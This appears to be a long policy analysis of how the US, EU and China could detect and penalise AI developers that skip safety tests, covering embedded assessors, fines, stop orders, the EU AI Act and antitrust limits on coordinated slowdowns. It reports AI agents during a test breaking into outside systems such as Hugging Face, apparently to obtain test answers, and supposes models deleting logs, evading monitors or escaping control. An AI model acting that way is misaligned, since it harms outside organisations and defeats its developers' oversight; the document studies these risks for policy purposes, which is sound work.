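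Incident reports would reveal the April model only after something had gone wrong. They are most reliable when the harm reaches outsiders, as in July, because the victims can also report it. If the model deleted its own logs or got round a monitor inside the company, only the developer would know, and reporting the incident would mean admitting that the developer had skipped the tests. A law could reduce the penalty for companies that come forward quickly. There may be many accidents that outsiders never hear about. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

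Employees are the most likely source of an early warning. The staff who normally run the tests would know they had not run them, and hundreds of colleagues might be using the model. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* finds that employees have good reason to stay silent. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those who leave could lose valuable future payouts. Its internal reporting channel runs through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

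Money could offset some of that risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, an employee whose evidence led to a $365 million fine would receive between $36.5 million and $109.5 million. A regulator would still need a specific lead, such as the name of the model, the date staff began using it and the test the company skipped. The people who spoke to Axios described a general danger, which is not enough for a prosecution.

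### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, outside researchers known as embedded assessors have begun working inside the two companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

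OpenAI followed on 16 November, making agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses models' inner workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the four organisations publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

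| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Whatever the two sides agree | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
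| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people check for four months whether models subvert controls | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and flagged behaviour | Also needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, for anything learned from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal only | Also may not publish results about internal-only models |
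| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |

If the developer in the example had signed Transluce's agreement, Transluce might discover the untested model in April but be unable to say so publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those on internal-only models. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is not a regulator. Transluce will also report which access requests the company refused.

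OpenAI controls much of what the assessors learn. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme falls short of the promise but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing good assessors.

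METR has stronger rights at Anthropic, where it can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic separately arranged METR's earlier 11-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in that study, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the study harder to check, but said the full details might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

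That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government. A state inspector could read the same documents, keep them confidential and pass them to an official with the power to act. The law could let the inspector demand records and question employees under oath, and the company could not choose its inspector. Private assessors and foreign agencies do not have these powers. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British testing institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

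The US Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner of a business refuses them entry. They do not have to suspect a crime, because a judge can approve a visit that is part of a neutral inspection plan. An AI law with such a plan could let inspectors visit every large developer without waiting for an informant.

### What a fine has to outweigh

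Suppose an inspector confirms that the developer never tested its April model. A penalty of $1 million a day for one violation would total $365 million over a full year, or 0.7% of the developer's $50 billion revenue. If the regulator found the model after 90 days, the penalty would be $90 million. A fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion.

Suppose that skipping the tests let the developer release its next product three months before its rival, and that this lead raised its revenue over those months by 20%. Its revenue is normally $12.5 billion in three months, so the lead brought in another $2.5 billion. If half of that was profit, the developer gained $1.25 billion from the violation. As in the two-company game, the fine times the chance of detection has to exceed that gain to deter the violation.

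| Penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | 0.2% | Too small even if detection is certain |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 0.7% | Too small even if detection is certain |
| 3% of revenue | $1.5 billion | 3% | 83% |
| 10% of revenue | $5 billion | 10% | 25% |

The result depends on the assumed gain. If the lead raised revenue by only 5%, the profit would be about $310 million, and a 3% fine would deter violations with a 21% chance of detection. A prosecutor might also count each skipped test as a separate violation, and ten violations would bring the daily fines to $3.65 billion a year. Another advantage of daily fines is that they keep growing for as long as a company hides what it is doing.

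But a company that seeks a lasting lead hopes to gain far more than three months of sales. If a successful shortcut raised the value of a $900 billion company like Anthropic by just 1%, its owners would gain $9 billion, six times the 3% fine. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $36 billion, or 72% of the developer's yearly revenue, to deter the shortcut. Few legislators would vote for such a fine, and a court might well strike it down as excessive.

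### Stop orders and personal liability

A stop order takes away the time a developer tried to gain by breaking the rules. If the developer began using a model three months early, a three-month halt removes its lead. This is enough only if the developer was sure to be caught. With a 25% chance of detection, the halt would have to last a year to cancel the expected gain. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day emergency orders could not easily serve this purpose, because each renewal depends on whether the danger continues, not on what punishment the developer deserves.

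A company that broke the rules would keep part of its advantage even after a long halt. By the time the regulator orders the halt, the model may have written thousands of lines of code and found better ways to train its successor. Officials can shut down the model and anything trained on its outputs, but the researchers will still know what they learned. Finding the violation early limits how much the company gains from it.

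An order that also covered a product already on sale would cost the developer much more. If that product earned half of the developer's revenue, 90 days off the market could cost more than $6 billion. But customers would also suffer, as they did when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. Officials who expect an outcry may hesitate to issue such an order, and the penalty won't deter companies that don't expect to face it.

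Personal liability penalises the people who decided to break the rules. Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executive who ordered the shortcut may keep a bonus for winning the race. The company can also pay an executive's fine, unless the law forbids it, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for them. The FRONTIER Act reserves prison for people who wilfully defy an emergency order, so nobody would go to prison for skipping the April tests.

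Prosecutors would find it hard to prove who knew what, because each manager in a large company can say that someone else was responsible for testing. A law could solve this by requiring a named executive to certify every quarter that each model in internal use has passed its tests. Knowingly signing a false certification would itself be a crime. However, executives who fear prosecution may report less and put less in writing. Prison is therefore a better punishment for deliberate lies than for honest mistakes about a model's abilities, which even experts dispute.

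### Who would do the work

The United States has very few officials who could carry out such an investigation. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had roughly 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million in total since 2024. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) puts CAISI's funding at about a tenth of its British counterpart's spending. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had received commitments of around $71 million from donors in six months.

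CAISI is small but technically capable. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But it tests what companies choose to give it, and it cannot search for models they have not mentioned. Sending six people to each of those five companies, as METR has done at Anthropic, would take all of CAISI's staff. Even six per company may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

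The amount of material in an investigation can quickly overwhelm a small team. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

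Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, while other proposals suggest $100 million. He would let the office pay more than normal civil-service salaries, borrow specialists from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories, and run its own classified computers. He would also make it an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, because the commerce secretary can currently dismiss its head.

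### Between a warning and a shutdown

In June the Commerce Department had few options between asking Anthropic for a fix and cutting off access to two models. Rasser proposes a series of escalating responses that would give officials more choices.

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who want to misuse the model | Fewer users, conditions on release and better logs |
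| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can get round | Temporary restrictions until the developer reduces the risk |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

In an emergency the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless, within 30 days, independent experts confirmed the finding and the agency then published or filed a written decision. Some object that nobody can review a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from an earlier review.

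For the April model, there would be no earlier results. Rasser also puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. This suits a model that officials have tested, but it would reward a developer for making sure that nobody knew how dangerous its model was. To avoid this, a law could require a developer that had skipped the tests to stop using the model internally until it had run them, and fine it for each day it had used the model without them. The government would then need evidence of danger only to keep the model out of use after the tests.

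## How do the European Union and China control their AI companies?

The European Union (EU) already has a regulator that can demand a developer's test records, and China reviews AI services before they open to the public. The EU's 27 countries share one law, the AI Act, which came into force in 2024. It applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the French developer Mistral AI. China's main rules date from 2023, and most of them concern the content AI services show the Chinese public.

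### What Europe requires of developers

The EU's AI Act regulates frontier developers through its rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

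Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the threshold for these models as 10²⁵ calculations in training, a tenth of California's. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but developers replace models so quickly that this exempts few of those that matter in the race.

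A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information than signatories will get.

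The safety chapter has one clause that could slow a company down. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must consider, among other things, whether the model could automate AI research. This looks like a broader promise than the pause that Anthropic gave up, but each company judges for itself what is acceptable. OpenAI, a signatory, still released GPT-6 Astra in September despite the model's critical cyber abilities.

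### The Commission's new powers

For the first year, the Commission could only talk to developers about these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

| Article of the Act | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To check whether a developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and to its source code | When the information is insufficient, or when the Act's expert panel warns of a systemic risk |
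| 93 | Call for compliance, for measures against a risk, or for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When "necessary and appropriate"; measures against a systemic risk need an evaluation first |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the developer breaks the rules |

Article 93 uses only the word "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for a company of Alphabet's size. The Commission can also discuss the problem with the developer first and make any remedy the developer offers binding. Christoph compares this to competition cases, in which a company can change its conduct without a formal finding against it. This gives European officials intermediate options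 between a warning and a shutdown, which the US Commerce Department lacked in June.

The Commission uses these powers itself, whereas 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff, enforce Europe's data protection law. The AI Office is also small, though much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. In the spring, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The research group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and employees of AI companies can report violations to it confidentially.

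### The agents that left their tests

The Commission's first important case concerns the accidents of July 2026. During a test of their ability to exploit security flaws, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Claude got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

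Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported, however, that Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public. In both accounts, the Commission depended on the companies for the information.

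The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most had failed to publish summaries of their training material. A second group of requests, to some of the most advanced developers, asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that several Chinese companies had also received requests. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (Таралеж, *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*).

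In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received the answers on 24 November. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were studying the replies.

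### Does the Act cover an accident during a test?

The companies' best defence is probably that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on unreleased models. If any of the Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents was already on sale, Anthropic would find it harder to rely on the exclusion for that model.

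According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official conceded that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The wording of the Act gives this argument little support. Putting a model on the market normally means supplying it to customers, and an escaped agent has no customers. The exclusion for testing does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which is what the agents ended up doing, but a company could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials.

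People familiar with the case gave Bloomberg another argument, that the break-ins may show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument has a firmer basis, because a developer with a systemic-risk model on the market must assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as its sale. Pistillo notes that this duty applies before release. The Commission would still have to connect the agents in the test to a model that the company sells in Europe. If it cannot, the Act may not cover the stage at which these accidents happened.

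Internal deployment raises a similar problem. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, argues that the Act can cover a system that a company uses only internally, because the Act applies when a provider supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union". But that phrase refers to AI systems, the products built around a model. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. The use must also take place in the EU, and the leading developers do most of their research elsewhere. A company that lets its programmers in California use an untested model from April would probably be outside the Act until it prepared to sell that model in Europe.

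The Act also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, and a developer could argue that a model that designs other models qualifies. In response, Pistillo draws an analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes laboratory experiments on less than a tonne of a substance a year from research aimed at a product. By that standard, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a system that improves the company's next commercial model would not. He admits that size is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

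### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act before much of it had taken effect. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

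The amendments did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. They did ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in January after such images, made with its Grok tool, appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU could go from the scandal to a ban in under a year partly because the harm was visible and nobody had to estimate its probability.

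### China reviews the service before it opens

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before launch. In practice, this requirement applies to ordinary chatbots. A company that builds on a model someone else has filed registers with a local office through a simpler process.

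Sabio warns in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, that the filing can affect which model a company chooses, where it hosts the model, how data moves and how it moderates content. A company that doesn't consider the requirements until its product is finished may find that the product cannot qualify. Services must respect "core socialist values" and avoid content the authorities forbid, so developers have to train or filter their models for political acceptability.

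By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of June the totals were 988 and 598. The regulator accepted about two new filings a day in September and October. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count services, not models or companies. The regulator's announcement lists only services that completed the process, so outsiders cannot work out how often it rejects companies.

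The Chinese rules generally do not require a filing for internal research or for systems that only a company's own employees use, and in this respect they resemble the European rules. A developer in Beijing can train a model and use it to build the next one without triggering the review. In August 2025 several ministries published draft ethics rules that would go further by requiring experts to review certain kinds of research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems and on systems that steer public opinion.

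### Labels, campaigns and summonses

Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a hidden label in the file's data. The European Union introduced a similar duty in August 2026.

Chinese regulators enforce their rules largely through campaigns. In 2025 the CAC ran one against the misuse of AI, starting with unfiled models and products that depended on them. In Shanghai, officials directed 15 large platforms to remove unfiled AI products, unauthorised face and voice cloning, and advertising for both. By June the platforms had removed more than 820,000 items, penalised over 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. That month, the Shanghai office also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, over vulgar content.

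Mondaq finds that local penalties mostly concern unsafe content and missing filings. In none of the cases it describes did a regulator hold back a frontier model because it might help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Chinese guidance on emergencies has similar priorities. It puts serious violations of socialist values in the same class of incident as large data leaks. Under the guidance, companies should alert the authorities at once if such violations happen five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users.

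### Shares, capital and chips

The Chinese state can also influence AI companies without using AI law. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that it holds "golden shares" in leading AI firms. These are typically small stakes with special rights, such as a seat on the board, so an official can object to a plan before it becomes public. The state can also block a company's access to investors. In November 2020, regulators halted the initial public offering of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest in history at the time.

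China's most important intervention in the AI race concerns chips. After the United States approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government discouraged developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get, because officials wanted demand to go to Chinese manufacturers. The government also directs where companies build data centres, under a plan to move computing from the crowded east to the west.

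Graylin and Rosenwasser see the H200 decision as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards artificial general intelligence, since a sprinting country would take the better chip. But a government preparing for a long race, in which it could lose a foreign supplier at any time, would probably make the same decision. The decision shows that Beijing will accept slower progress to become self-sufficient, but not whether it would do the same for safety.

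### Europe, China and the United States compared

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does approval come before release? | No. Review is voluntary, though officials can press a company to wait | No. The developer judges its own risks and the Commission can intervene | Yes for most public services, no for internal use |
| Which harms does the state target? | Mainly cyberattacks and other threats to national security | Large-scale harm, including loss of control, and threats to fundamental rights | Mainly forbidden content, along with fraud, data leaks and harm to children |
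| How fast can it act? | Within hours, using export controls | So far, over months | Quickly against a service; filing can hold up a launch |
| Can a company challenge the decision? | Yes in court, but with difficulty over export controls | Yes, with a right to reasons, a hearing and an appeal to EU courts | On paper, but seldom in practice against a central regulator |

China comes closest to licensing. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that its record disproves the American fear that review before release would cripple an industry. The 1,245 filings are good evidence that officials can process many services without stopping the market, but weaker evidence that they could do the same with a safety review. An examiner can ask a chatbot a list of forbidden questions and read the answers. Regulators have no such test for loss of control, so reviewing a model for that risk would take longer and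 give a less certain result.

The EU's list of harms is closest to the one in the FRONTIER Act. The American government's tests under the June order cover only cyber abilities. Chinese rules place more emphasis than either on what a model might lead people to believe about the government. Such rules do little to prevent a catastrophic accident, though some of the methods that reliably stop a model from discussing a forbidden subject may also be useful for other restrictions.

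Washington acted faster than Brussels in response to events a month apart. Anthropic switched off its models on the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Five months after the July break-ins, the Commission had sent letters and received replies. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since its powers began only in August. The Act does not require the Commission to go so slowly, because the European Commission's *Article 93* says the AI Office "may" hold a dialogue before a measure, not that it must. But the Commission has few staff, an untested law and reason to fear losing its first big court case.

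The Commission also has to consider the American government. Soares reports that when it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A formal case against two of America's most valuable developers would provoke him further. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Christoph's comparison with the EU's law on online platforms suggests that fines may take time. The Commission opened cases against several large platforms within months of that law taking effect, and none led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the platforms still took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating.

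The EU is slow partly because it gives developers a fair process. Those under investigation have procedural rights taken from EU product law (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*), including reasons for a decision and, except in urgent cases, a chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic got neither reasons nor a chance to respond in June. A Chinese company can in principle appeal against an official penalty, but it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next filing, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. It has even less to appeal against when officials give it an informal instruction about chips. American companies are in a similar position when the White House merely asks them to hold back a model, although they can refuse and complain in public.

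### Has either of them slowed development?

EU rules have mostly changed what companies publish and how they present their products. Companies have to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, and developers have to describe their training material. By early December the Commission had not ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to restrict a model over the break-ins. Such an order would cover only the European market, so the company could go on training and using the model at home. It would lose European customers, which might make it more careful, but its rivals would gain them.

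Some critics say that Europe has also slowed AI by driving developers out. Graylin and Rosenwasser favour regulation but cite Europe's near lack of frontier companies as a warning against too much of it, though they add that European startups have trouble raising money. The timing is evidence against blaming the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, when American companies already had a large lead. Older laws on data and competition may have had more effect, but they also affected American companies in Europe.

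In China, the filing rules have probably delayed particular products and made companies put effort into censorship that could have gone into better models, but they have not prevented very rapid growth. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, and Chinese developers kept releasing strong open-weight models throughout the year. The day after Anthropic switched off its two models in June, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

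Government pressure not to buy the H200 chip is the Chinese measure most likely to have slowed the training of frontier models. A developer with worse chips needs more of them, more electricity or more time for the same training run. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not estimate the delay, and developers could make up some of it with more efficient methods. The pressure affected every Chinese developer that followed the government's advice, so none of them gained much on the others by complying. Officials applied it without publishing a rule, to help Chinese chipmakers.

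## Can a government slow all its AI companies at once?

Restricting one developer mostly sends its customers to rivals, as the June restrictions on Anthropic did. A government that wants to slow the race has to slow all the leading developers at once, either by letting them agree to it or by ordering it. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked the US government to help with both.

### The September call

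In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

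Amodei proposed that each developer admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he suggested that the limits could apply to training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. In a footnote he asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he thought regulating all US frontier companies would work best, since it would also cover unwilling ones.

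The phrase came from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by employees of the large developers. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed it.

Other company heads responded within hours but did not all endorse the same thing. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to his company's plan for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding them would let the race continue,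 because a company could still use the withheld model to build the next one. None of the three named a limit that his company would accept.

The only firm promise was therefore the one about evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds that promise credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy. The Italian newspaper points out that the rest of the plan consists of demands for state action that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

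### Washington's reply

Trump immediately rejected a slowdown, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". In a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during a conference in Los Angeles, he repeated that the danger was a hoax. Huang also considers the risks overblown.

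Companies ask for regulation when it suits them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that organisations reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, and suggests that probably not all of it was spent on getting fewer rules.

Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that they had a selfish reason to slow down, because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He was right that no law forbids a company from slowing down alone. But Amodei had asked for permission for companies to slow down together, and neither Trump nor Sacks offered the antitrust waiver this might require.

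The Justice Department had already shown little sympathy for such requests. Speaking for the department's Antitrust Division, Alford (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the division opposes both private conduct and public regulations that threaten American competition.

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump unveiled the voluntary accord on safety controls, which does not limit the speed of AI development. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had indicated support for Amodei's call, attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

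### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to restrict output, per se, without considering the companies' reasons. If several developers promised one another not to train a larger model before next summer, a court could easily call that a restriction of output.

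Safety has failed as an antitrust defence before. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts might treat frontier AI more leniently, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who never dealt with the companies. But a developer that relied on this view would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

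The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has found and fixed the problem. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but none can be confident that the others will follow. A formal pact gives them that confidence but carries the greatest legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though a court might still treat them as an agreement between the developers, since one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause dependable are also evidence of an agreement.

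Developers can reduce their antitrust risk by agreeing on less. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research promise carries much less legal risk but does not reduce the pressure to hurry. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint testing and information sharing that would clearly do good.

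### Getting permission

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers protection from antitrust law without a new law. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum suggests that developers could use it to pause the growth in the size of training runs or to agree on its pace.

The procedure requires the president, or an official with delegated power, to find a condition that may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. Meetings require public notice, an official as chair and a full transcript. The sponsoring official must then certify that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be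 renewed.

A company that follows such an agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those brought under state law. It loses the defence if its opponent shows that it intended to violate antitrust law. The defence covers only what the agreement allows, so it would not protect developers that used their meetings to discuss prices.

Past agreements have mostly helped companies supply more of something. Shipping companies have used them to plan how to carry military cargo and fuel in a crisis. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up so that manufacturers and distributors could coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and other medical goods during the pandemic. An agreement to build less would be new, though section 708 does not clearly exclude it. The larger obstacle in 2026 was political, because the president, who called the danger a hoax,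 would have had to approve the finding that it threatened the country.

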